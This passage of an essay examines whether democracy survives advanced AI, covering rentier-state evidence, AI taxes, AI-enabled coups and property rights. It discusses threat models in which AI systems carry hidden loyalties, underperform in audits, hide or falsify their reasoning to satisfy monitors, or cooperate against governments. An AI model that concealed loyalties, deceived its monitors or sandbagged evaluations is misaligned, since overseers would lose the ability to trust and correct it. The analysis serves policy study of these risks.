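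Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the state would step in, or that an angry public could make it do so, if the economy stopped serving people. The first is that institutions can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. The second is that the pressure to automate acts on companies, governments and culture at the same time, so the institution that is supposed to correct the others may have the same problem.

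The third reason is that the most popular remedy, taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone, would make people more vulnerable to the state. It would replace their lost income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes and could threaten to withhold the payments they relied on. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that people would even get the income. Industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions, and elites who no longer depend on workers would have no such incentive to support a basic income or keep paying for public schools. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk that deserves attention, not as the most likely outcome.

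### A ruler's arithmetic

In the earlier example based on Olson's bandits, the autocrat collected 25 in tax. Suppose people would produce nothing worth taxing unless he spent 10 on schools, clinics and roads. Spending the 10 leaves him 15 ahead, and this incentive leads him to provide the services even if he cares about no one.

Now suppose machines do most of the work and bring a ruler 200, while even healthy and educated people could pay only 5 in tax. The services still cost 10, so he loses 5 by providing them. He could easily afford the loss, but a purely selfish ruler has no reason to accept it, because the machines earn him 200 either way.

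Fear of revolt can give a ruler a reason to fund public services when revenue no longer does. If closing the clinics would create a 5 per cent chance of a revolt in which he loses the machines, keeping the clinics open saves him an expected loss of 10, and the services pay for themselves again. If surveillance and armed drones reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the saving falls to 2 and he closes the clinics.

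| The ruler's situation | Tax the services make possible | Expected loss from revolt they prevent | Cost of the services | Ruler's gain from providing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 25 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Machines do the work | 5 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Machines do the work, and revolt is a real danger | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Machines do the work and the policing | 5 | 2 | 10 | −3 |

An election can let people remove a leader without a violent revolt. A president who would lose office for closing clinics will keep them open even if they bring in no money. But this works only if presidents who lose elections leave. Today, a president who refuses to leave needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and AI might take over some of those jobs.

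The example is harsh in assuming a ruler with no goodwill. The services would cost him 5 out of an income of 200, so a ruler who cared even slightly about his subjects might well pay for them. This is Garfinkel's point about abundance, and it is a reason for hope. But people would then depend on the ruler's charity, and the next ruler might be less charitable.

### How much work do machines have to take?

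Workers' leverage need not decline steadily as machines take over more work. If an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, wages total 60. If automation then doubles output and cuts the workers' share to 40 per cent, wages rise to 80. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, the workers' share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest. In a competitive market, technology that reduced the share would therefore raise pay. Workers could still lose if the share fell because a few companies had gained the power to overcharge.

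People whose wages are rising also pay more tax, so AI might make citizens more valuable to their governments for some time. But in a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early part of automation and then collapse shortly before it is complete. If something similar happened in reality, voters would have little reason to worry until they were about to lose their leverage.

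Some people doubt that the world would ever settle into this state. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that compares income from AI to income from oil, objects that an AI able to do every job could also design weapons, and that its makers would barely understand it. The reader therefore expects many competing groups and ever more dangerous systems, rather than a few owners in secure control of a stable technology. Garfinkel assumes in his analysis that people still make the political decisions. The leverage argument therefore applies only if people keep control of AI.

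### The oil states

No country has yet run without human work, so the closest real comparison is with governments funded by oil, which political scientists call rentier states. Their rulers can pay for an army and a palace without taxing their citizens, so the leverage argument predicts that they will share less power.

Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Paldam and Saadaoui (2025), in *Oil countries*, studied 18 OPEC members that were poor when they discovered oil. Countries normally become more democratic as they grow rich, but in these countries the new wealth strengthened existing authoritarian rule.

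A better test is what happens when the oil runs down and rulers need their people again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. War and bad government can also cut oil production, so this is not a perfect experiment, but it strongly supports the idea that rulers share power when they need people.

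The history of the oil industry fits this explanation too. There is little sign that oil held back democracy before the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil companies and began to keep most of the money.

In data covering 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, greater dependence on natural resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy for over sixty years, with honest officials and an active press, when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. Its government put the oil money in a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Norway remains one of the most democratic countries in the world.

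The oil states suggest that the leverage argument is better at explaining why dictatorships last than at predicting that democracies will fall, which is encouraging for old democracies. But Norway doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing its people, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of its revenue, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve as conscripts. Venezuela is a less encouraging case. It had held competitive elections since 1958 while living largely on oil, but it slid into autocracy after Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998.

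AI might also be worse for democracy than oil. A ruler who depends on oil still needs engineers and guards, while a sufficiently advanced AI could do both jobs. Oil eventually runs out, which gives even a king some reason to educate his subjects, but income from AI might not run out.

People without leverage can fare very differently from one country to another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, about $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per thousand born in 1971 to 9 per thousand by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's sultan began his reign fighting an armed rebellion and spent money to prevent another, as in the third row of the table above. Von Knebel suspects that autocracies like those of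 the Gulf, which buy popular support with public services, could be the most stable kind.

### Can institutions outlive their causes?

Norway's experience gives some support to the view that democratic institutions will last. An established democracy creates people with a stake in it, such as party members, judges and generals trained to obey civilians. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman finds that recent backsliding is no faster than in some earlier periods, and that the lower incomes and young institutions of newer democracies explain it well. In a draft of the same work, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), he estimates that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low, far below the estimated risk for any democracy that has failed.

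These estimates come from a world in which governments needed their citizens. If the leverage this gave citizens has helped keep rich democracies safe, we cannot use these estimates to predict how those democracies would fare without it. Von Knebel cites a less reassuring finding from the same kind of data, that only about a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid a complete breakdown, and that economic growth makes a slide less likely to start but does not stop one.

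Citizens could also lose faith in democracy. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 people of working age in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more inclined to see the political system as rigged, and the link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status. A basic income might not restore their faith, since a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120 per cent of their pay to leave it. The survey suggests that public support for democracy could weaken just when democracy needs defending, but it cannot show that fear of AI causes distrust, because pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics.

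Garfinkel doubts that habit could keep democracy going for centuries after its causes had gone. Habit may be enough if we need democracy only to get people safely through a transition of ten or twenty years. But if we need it to correct mistakes for as long as civilisation lasts, habit almost certainly won't be enough, and people would need some new source of leverage.

### Taxing AI in time

Voters could try to use their leverage while they still have it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already bill many customers by the token, so the government could charge the companies a percentage of each sale.

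Under the proposal, the data centres that run the models would check companies' reported sales, since companies might under-report them. The data centres would first try to verify the number of tokens from the outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system's internal workings. The customer's country of residence would collect the tax, so poorer countries would get some revenue from AI even if they had no AI companies or data centres.

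Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They support this with the comparison to oil states, but wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A more serious problem is that their tax would apply only to final consumers. If a bank replaces its accountants with AI, the tokens it buys are an untaxed business expense, and the treasury loses the accountants' income tax. A household that bought $20 worth of tokens a month would pay $24 a year in tax. Unless households bought far more AI than that, the rate would have to be very high to replace taxes on wages.

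Even if a tax raised plenty of money, a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal it, or keep it and stop sharing the proceeds. The more the government relied on this revenue, the more it would resemble an oil state. Kulveit and colleagues also favour taxing AI revenue, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. As AI becomes more valuable, companies gain more from evading the rules, and countries that restrain themselves may fall behind.

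An early tax could still be worth having as a stopgap. It would pay for services while elections still worked, and it would be easier to pass now than after AI companies had become the government's main source of income. Norway similarly had its institutions in place before its oil money arrived.

### Will people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out politics. In them, technology advances, institutions adapt, people look on, and feedback only makes things worse. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do to them, possibly long before it happens. "Social singularity" is Jedlička's term for a sudden upheaval set off by the mere expectation of superintelligence. People who depend on AI companies for their living could form one political bloc, and people who have lost their jobs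 another. Countries would also respond very differently to the same technology because of Europe's labour protections, America's markets and the Chinese Communist Party's rule, so a single worldwide loss of power is less likely.

This is a fair criticism, because people do fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but both movements lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, few of whom could vote. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023, because the studios still needed writers.

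Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will quietly accept losing power, but it works best early, while employers and governments still depend on workers. Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than weavers were. They could change what happens if they act in time, but they will be in a weaker position than the Luddites if they wait until robots do the policing as well as the work.

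### What this means for each side

If the pessimists are right that democracy cannot last long once machines do the work, anyone who believes a good singularity needs democracy must expect the singularity to go badly. Showing that democracy is necessary would not help anyone preserve it.

The risk of gradual disempowerment could also be a reason to slow the transition. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. A slower transition would keep people's work valuable for longer and give them time to find a plan while they could still insist on it. But a country that slows down alone risks being overtaken, so rival countries would have to agree to slow down together.

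The end of the need for human work would also weaken any case the other side might make for giving up on democracy and relying on markets instead. Most people take part in markets by selling their work, and they would lose that income at the same time as their leverage over the government. They would have to live on what they owned, and it is unclear whether ownership would protect them. The freedom to leave also depends on leverage. China recruits chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea because it needs them, and a country whose AI designs its chips would have much less reason to welcome them.

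In one respect, the market protects people less than democracy does. A person whose work is worth nothing earns nothing in the labour market, even if everyone obeys its rules. That person still has a full vote under democracy's rules, so democracy fails them completely only if somebody breaks those rules or makes them meaningless.

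## Could a small group take power, and would democratic institutions stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing power through many small decisions that nobody makes for that purpose. A small group in control of a superintelligence could take power deliberately and much faster. This possibility is the strongest argument for democratic institutions. Every protection in the dispute works only while nobody can override it. Court orders, title deeds and personal AIs much weaker than the ruler's are useless against someone who can defeat the police. Whoever controlled a superintelligence far stronger than everything else could end every other check on power, so people would have to stop a takeover before it happened. Legislatures, courts and law-abiding armies already have the authority and the force to try.

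This argument has two weak points. Institutions might be too slow or too poorly informed to stop the plotters, and the plotters might themselves run the institutions.

### Why plotters need accomplices

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. But 190 of the 300 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to lift the decree, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after announcing it. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out of the chamber and that he had disobeyed. The constitution gave the legislators the right to overrule the president, but they could use it partly because soldiers held back.

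Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this kind of reluctance matters. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who cooperate. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer tempted to join a plot expects it to fail.

AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who could refuse to take part, even if nobody becomes more willing to join. Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each independently complies with probability 0.8. The chance that all of them comply is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If AI does the work of 18 of them, the plot needs only two people, and the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent.

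Real people don't decide independently. Soldiers are more likely to obey when they see others obeying, and if all 20 copied the first, the chance that they all comply would be 80 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a single refusal ruins the plot. If any 16 of the 20 were enough, there would be enough people 63 per cent of the time. So the example probably exaggerates both how safe we are now and how much difference AI would make. The need for accomplices protects people best when someone who refuses can also warn everyone else.

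Rulers can be overthrown by their own subordinates, so they usually choose them for loyalty over talent, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026). The generals who are best at winning wars are also the best placed to mount a coup. But a state run by loyal, mediocre officials makes bad decisions and handles crises poorly. AI could help dictators avoid this tradeoff in two ways. It could watch subordinates more closely, for example by flagging a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. It could also replace the subordinates altogether.

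Replacing generals with robots would not make a dictator fully independent, because engineers would still have to build, update and repair the machines. The main threat to him might shift from his generals to those engineers, unless AI also did the engineering or the engineers' employer was the one trying to take power.

### Three ways to do without accomplices

Forethought identifies three developments that could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. All three require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

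The most obvious way for a small group to take power is with an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

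Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI obey the law but doubts that this will be enough. It is hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. The robot has to follow orders reliably enough to be useful as a soldier, but still refuse orders that endanger the constitution. Many of South Korea's soldiers dealt with this problem by moving slowly, and it isn't clear how anyone would train a machine to do that.

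AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while serving someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, the company head could order one generation of systems to make the next one secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. When an army inspected a system before buying it, the secret loyalty might have originated several generations earlier.

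In 2025 Forethought still thought it would be difficult to plant a loyalty in a model unnoticed, because researchers could train models to deceive people only in basic ways that were easy to discover. This is less reassuring now. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the companies' most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning, or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Nobody planted a loyalty in these models, but an auditor looking for one would have to get past the same kind of concealment.

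The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else. They can use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons even if the army has no robots. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a group would not need to match the whole army.

The three dangers reinforce one another. In one fictional scenario, the US government puts all advanced AI development into a single project to protect national security. The project's director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems build a hidden loyalty to him into everything they produce. The armed forces adopt the technology because it is the best available, and nobody outside the project can check it properly. When the president tries to escalate a conflict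 abroad, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

Solving alignment would not prevent any of this. In *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare this danger with the more familiar one that AI will seize power for itself. The steps are almost identical, except that a small group controls the superhuman AI and uses it to seize power. They consider the two risks comparably important but coups much more neglected.

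Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. Steckler is writing about AI systems that act on their own, but the same doubt applies to a company head trying to take power with a superintelligence but no army. It applies much less to a president, who already commands an army.

### Models that only their makers can use

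Exclusive access already exists to some degree. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the companies have released. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones inside the companies permanently.

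This is strong evidence of a gap between the companies and the public, but weaker evidence that a coup is close. The same sources say the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. They also say the models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, so a plotter would take a great risk by relying on them. Many employees, not just a few executives, know what the models can do, and more than two dozen people were willing to talk to a reporter. This sort of human check protects us today, but if AI took over those people's jobs, there would be far fewer people to raise the alarm.

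The gap could also widen quickly. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the top companies have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. While progress is steady, a few months' lead means a slightly better product. But if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Rivals might catch up eventually, but for some time nobody else's AI could defend against the leading company's, so the police and the army would have to buy their protection from that company.

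Cotra would require companies to sell any model that they use internally, so that no company could keep its best AI to itself. Companies would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. An outside body would check that companies complied with both rules.

Mills describes a problem with the rule about selling models. If a model were too dangerous to sell, the company would have to either stop using it, even for research on how to make it safe, or sell it to anyone who could pay. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is true, but neither does releasing it. Access to powerful AI has to be restricted to keep it from criminals, but widened to stop a few executives from having it to themselves. Whether wide access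 would be a good remedy depends on what ordinary people could do with AI, for themselves and to others.

One compromise would be to give several independent bodies access, rather than everyone. A legislature's technical staff, a court-appointed auditor and a rival company could use the model to look for abuses. They would have to keep it secure, but thieves and terrorists would have far fewer opportunities than if the company sold it openly.

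### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought recommends safeguards of this kind for both companies and governments. Companies would add rules against helping with coups to the documents that set out how their models should behave, and independent groups would try to make the models break those rules. Governments would require these measures through laws and purchasing contracts. They would also build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, so that a president's staff would not be the only officials who understood what the AI could do.

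| Danger | Safeguards Forethought proposes | How a plotter might get round them |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | AI that follows the law; military AI from several suppliers; nobody in command of enough of it to stage a coup | Use a war or emergency to demand obedience to the leader |
| Hidden loyalties | Audits of the models, their training data and the code that trains them; security that also binds senior executives | Have better AI than the auditors |
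| Exclusive access | Disclosure of what models can do and how companies use their computing power; access for several independent bodies | Have the AI underperform in tests, or refuse access on security grounds |

One of these safeguards is to use several suppliers. If five companies each provide a fifth of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's products gives the plotter only a fifth of the robots, and the others can resist. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If all five build their robots around the same AI model, the plotter needs to corrupt only that model. Even a fifth of the robots could be enough to take power if the rest didn't resist.

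A more serious problem is that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought admits this but thinks safeguards would still help. No one person can cancel a law or a technical limit that several parties enforce. Many leaders might also never consider seizing power unless they saw an easy way to do it. As long as nobody knows who will end up with the strongest AI, even very powerful people have a reason to accept limits on whoever does.

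The English factions of 1688 accepted a shared parliament for much the same reason. But a leader who is clearly winning has much less reason to accept limits, so a bargain like this has to be made early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks AI capable of overthrowing governments could arrive within a year if current trends continue, though it might well take longer. Most legislatures would struggle to design a new system of military oversight within a year.

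The safeguards now in place are much weaker than those Forethought wants. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking the commitment.

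Company boards have a poor record of controlling the people who run AI companies. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned five days later after nearly all employees threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI could not build AI without them. If AI systems did all the research, a chief executive would not need the employees' support, but the board could also replace the chief executive more easily, without losing the staff. Whether the board or the chief executive prevailed would depend on whose orders the AI systems followed.

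### Power without a coup

All of these safeguards are easier to use against a plot than against a gradual change that breaks no law. In an interview with Qureshi for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that a few people could gain extreme power without a dramatic end to democracy. In her scenario, Americans still vote, and the candidate with the most attractive handouts wins. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what the country invests in and shapes what people read and believe. People accept this because they are getting richer.

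Hadshar argues that checks and balances evolved over centuries to deal with people working at human speed. A legislative committee might need months to investigate a single decision. An organisation with a vast AI workforce could make thousands of decisions in that time, and the committee might not find out which ones mattered.

But if elections were still honest, an outsider could campaign against the oligarchs and win, which nobody could do after a military coup. So the scenario depends heavily on the oligarchs controlling information. Voters would need to find out who was really making the decisions, and to care. Giving legislators and journalists good AI of their own could help voters find out, but it is harder to see what would help if voters knew and were content.

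### How likely is it?

The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter. Torges puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people learn to align it with whoever controls it.

That would be an enormous change. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Even the most powerful people have to deal with many others they cannot command.

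Most of the risk in Torges's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total risk. Torges puts this figure low mainly because officials in the company's home government can notice its growing strength and intervene.

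Torges combined gut estimates of the totals with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can expose a mistake, but the result is still a guess. Torges says that the ranges are wide, and there are no past superintelligences to test them against. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the 23 per cent estimate, because the ranking rests on reasons that people can debate.

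The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gives the first an 80 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happens, would put the overall chance at about 9 per cent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). That figure leaves out any coups that happen when alignment fails. Forethought warns that plotters might seize power with an AI that only appeared to obey them, and then lose it to the AI.

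If Torges is right, the state is the main reason a company takeover is unlikely, so weakening the state or replacing it with private arrangements would make one more likely. But strengthening the government could make the larger danger worse if the extra power went to the president or prime minister. The estimate therefore supports strong legislatures, independent courts and a professional army more than it supports a strong executive.

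A reader of Cotra's essay has a similar view of where the danger lies, and thinks the state is much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies than to be overpowered by one. After nationalisation, the executive branch could decide which values the strongest AI systems learned and who was allowed to use them.

Anthropic and the US Department of War have already fought publicly over this kind of control, in a dispute that Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute shows that a company can refuse a government, which makes an alliance between the two less certain. But refusing can harm the company, and the government can then look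 for a more willing one.

### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

Dickens thinks the danger is much greater than one in four. In an April 2026 essay, Dickens argues that superintelligence would by "strong default" end liberal democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned and no matter which country built it. Liberal democracy relies on a balance of power that keeps any single bad actor from doing too much damage. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, which would end that balance.

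Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress could pass a law requiring DARPA to hand over control, but DARPA could ignore it. Elections would continue only if the person in control allowed them.

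Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that democracies have already built an overwhelmingly powerful weapon, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not become a dictator. But Oppenheimer could not have used the bomb on his own. The project employed more than 100,000 people, the army controlled it, and aircrews had to deliver the weapon. A bomb also can't collect taxes or arrest opponents. The American experience with nuclear weapons is good evidence that people in democratic institutions can handle great power responsibly, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with a weapon that needs no crew.

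The same reader expected the government to notice and step in before DARPA's AI became unbeatable, and thought DARPA's staff would probably hand over control voluntarily anyway, because seizing power is not in the agency's culture. Dickens answered that DARPA was just an example, but the reader thought the point applied to most organisations that could plausibly build such an AI. Anthropic, for instance, responded to its models' ability to find security flaws by launching a project to fix them.

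This is the best of the replies, because timing matters a great deal. A government that acts while its army can still win does not need to defeat a superintelligence, but it does need to know in time that it has to act. When Forethought published its report, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do, and in 2026 the public learned a good deal about those models from employees who talked to a reporter. Good intentions are also less reliable than they look, because a leader may keep control out of a sincere belief that a rival would do something worse with the technology.

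Other readers doubted that there would be only one superintelligence, and thought that several might restrain one another. That would work only if the systems stayed roughly equal, which very fast self-improvement could prevent. Cotra adds that different countries' AI systems will probably have similar training. If the systems running the American and Chinese armies were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments even if their goals differed.

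Dickens's argument also assumes that "whoever controls" the superintelligence must be one person or a small clique. An army can already defeat a parliament, but democracies survive because control of the army is spread over many people. If a superintelligence would carry out major orders only when the president, the legislature and a court had all approved them, none of the three could use it to remove the others. They might still conspire, but that would take many more people than a takeover by one programme director with sole access. So Dickens is right about undivided control, and whether democratic institutions could stop a takeover depends largely on whether anyone divides control before the AI becomes too powerful to take away from whoever holds it.

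Dickens sees two ways that democracy might survive. AI could improve slowly and spread widely enough for a balance of power to last, though Dickens thinks spreading it would probably make terrorism and misalignment worse. Or the superintelligence could refuse any order that violated civil liberties. For that, legislators would have to open the training process to auditors and require companies to teach the AI to value liberal democracy, while the companies were still weak enough to obey. Dickens does not know how such laws would work or how anyone would enforce them, but considers the outcome at least conceivable.

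An AI that refuses to help a tyrant might also refuse to let honest people correct a mistake in its training. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts correction from its operators. One reader suggested building a corrigible AI that does research, keeping it inside the company, and ordering it to design a second AI that would protect democracy and refuse any order to stop. Dickens replied that this only moves the problem to the first AI, because people would have to trust that it was corrigible. They would also have to trust whoever gave it the order.

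### Must democracies get there first?

If superintelligence can make its owner unbeatable, who gets it first seems to matter a great deal. The argument for racing is that democracies must stay ahead because somebody will build it, a dictator who had it could rule forever, and an elected government would be more likely to share its benefits and give up its power.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the equipment they would need to keep up. The coalition would use its military advantage to deter attacks and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined it.

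History gives this idea some support. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it did not use its monopoly to conquer the world. Few people think Stalin would have been as restrained with the same monopoly. Torges's ranking also supports the idea, because it lists an autocracy overtaking the democracies as one of the two largest routes to rule by a tiny group.

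The other main route to taking power is for an elected leader to work with an AI company, and an AI race makes this easier. Racing gives a government reasons to merge competing AI projects, keep their work secret and put AI into the armed forces quickly. If a leader later wanted to stay in office illegally, much of the preparation would already be done. Forethought expects less scrutiny of military AI during a crisis, and advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

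Racing also affects safety, and it could raise the total risk even if it makes an autocratic takeover less likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without a race there is a 12 per cent chance that an autocrat takes control of the world, an 8 per cent chance that an elected leader does, and a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of the AI. Only one of these can happen, so the total risk is 30 per cent. If racing halves the first risk to 6 per cent but raises the second to 11 per cent and the third to 15 per cent, the total rises to 32 per cent. With slightly different numbers, racing would be the better choice, so people who agree about the dangers of autocracy can still reasonably disagree about racing.

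Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their AI safe. That is a reason to want one developer comfortably ahead, but such a developer is also the hardest to restrain. A democracy can increase its lead by restricting a rival's supply of chips, without its own companies working any faster, but the extra time helps only if those companies spend it on safety. Rivals could reduce the pressure on both sides by agreeing to slow down, if each could check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

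In this debate, "democracies" also means only one or two countries. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country led in AI. One of Dickens's non-American readers observed that more than 95 per cent of the world's people have no vote in American elections. They would depend on Congress and the American courts to restrain a president they could not remove, much as the people of Hong Kong once depended on the parliament in London.

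*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will give them. The case for a democracy winning the AI race depends on its leaders still having to answer to courts, legislators and voters when they win. If a government exempts its AI project from all three to go faster, most of the reasons for wanting it to win no longer apply.

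## Could property rights protect people without democracy?

Even elected governments might fail to restrain whoever controls the strongest AI, so people could try relying on their property instead. Shareholders don't need to win elections to collect dividends, and many pensioners live comfortably in foreign countries where they can't vote. In 2009 Robin Hanson suggested that people could similarly live off their property among machines far more capable than themselves.

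### Retiring among the robots

Hanson had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that would never outrank them. Experts at a workshop he attended were mostly willing to accept very capable robots but thought it vital that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had missed the big picture too. People who have to choose a new country don't start with a survey of its inhabitants' values. They look for a place where they can get what they need and where thieves will leave them alone. His argument has five steps:

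1. What makes a place good for a newcomer is peace, secure property and useful trade, much more than whether the inhabitants share the newcomer's values.
2. Capable robots will need a law to keep the peace among themselves.
3. The same law will protect people's lives and property.
4. The robot economy will be so rich that people can live comfortably on what they already own, even when nobody wants to hire them.
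5. People can therefore live well among robots with strange values, like retirees in a foreign country.

Hanson says people could have a long and prosperous future if robots share their law with them, though he doesn't promise that robots will. He concludes that creating and preserving a good law matters most. His argument doesn't require anyone to vote. In his comparison with immigration, he mentions voting only as a danger, because newcomers might vote to overturn the law under which everyone prospers.

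People who lived on shares in a robot economy would have less protection than retirees abroad. A British pensioner in Spain can go home if things turn bad, and her own government will complain if Spain robs her. Spanish shopkeepers want her to stay because she brings in money from abroad. The shareholders would have no home country to return to, and their income would come out of what the robots produced. They would be more like absentee landlords, and people who live on what others produce are safer with allies in the legislature. Ireland's landlords lost most of their estates in the decades around 1900, after their tenants organised and many tenants gained the vote. The landlords still came away with a good deal of money because Parliament in London, where landowners filled much of the upper house, arranged to buy them out.

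Robots might also not need property law among themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that millions of copies of one AI with the same goal might act as a single decision-maker. They would then have no more use for property law between them than two departments of one company do. Hanson's argument therefore depends on a multipolar world, with many independent owners who have reason to fear one another.

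A commenter on Hanson's essay thought this was the main problem. The commenter wrote that people fear robots will centralise power and oppress everyone else, as men with swords did for 6,000 years. In the commenter's view, fair markets have appeared only where something stopped the elite from cheating, so a law that protects people must also prevent centralised power. The commenter hoped that many competing AIs would restrain one another. Medieval Iceland also had competing protectors, but its law let a few families buy up the chieftaincies.

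### Could robots write people out of the law?

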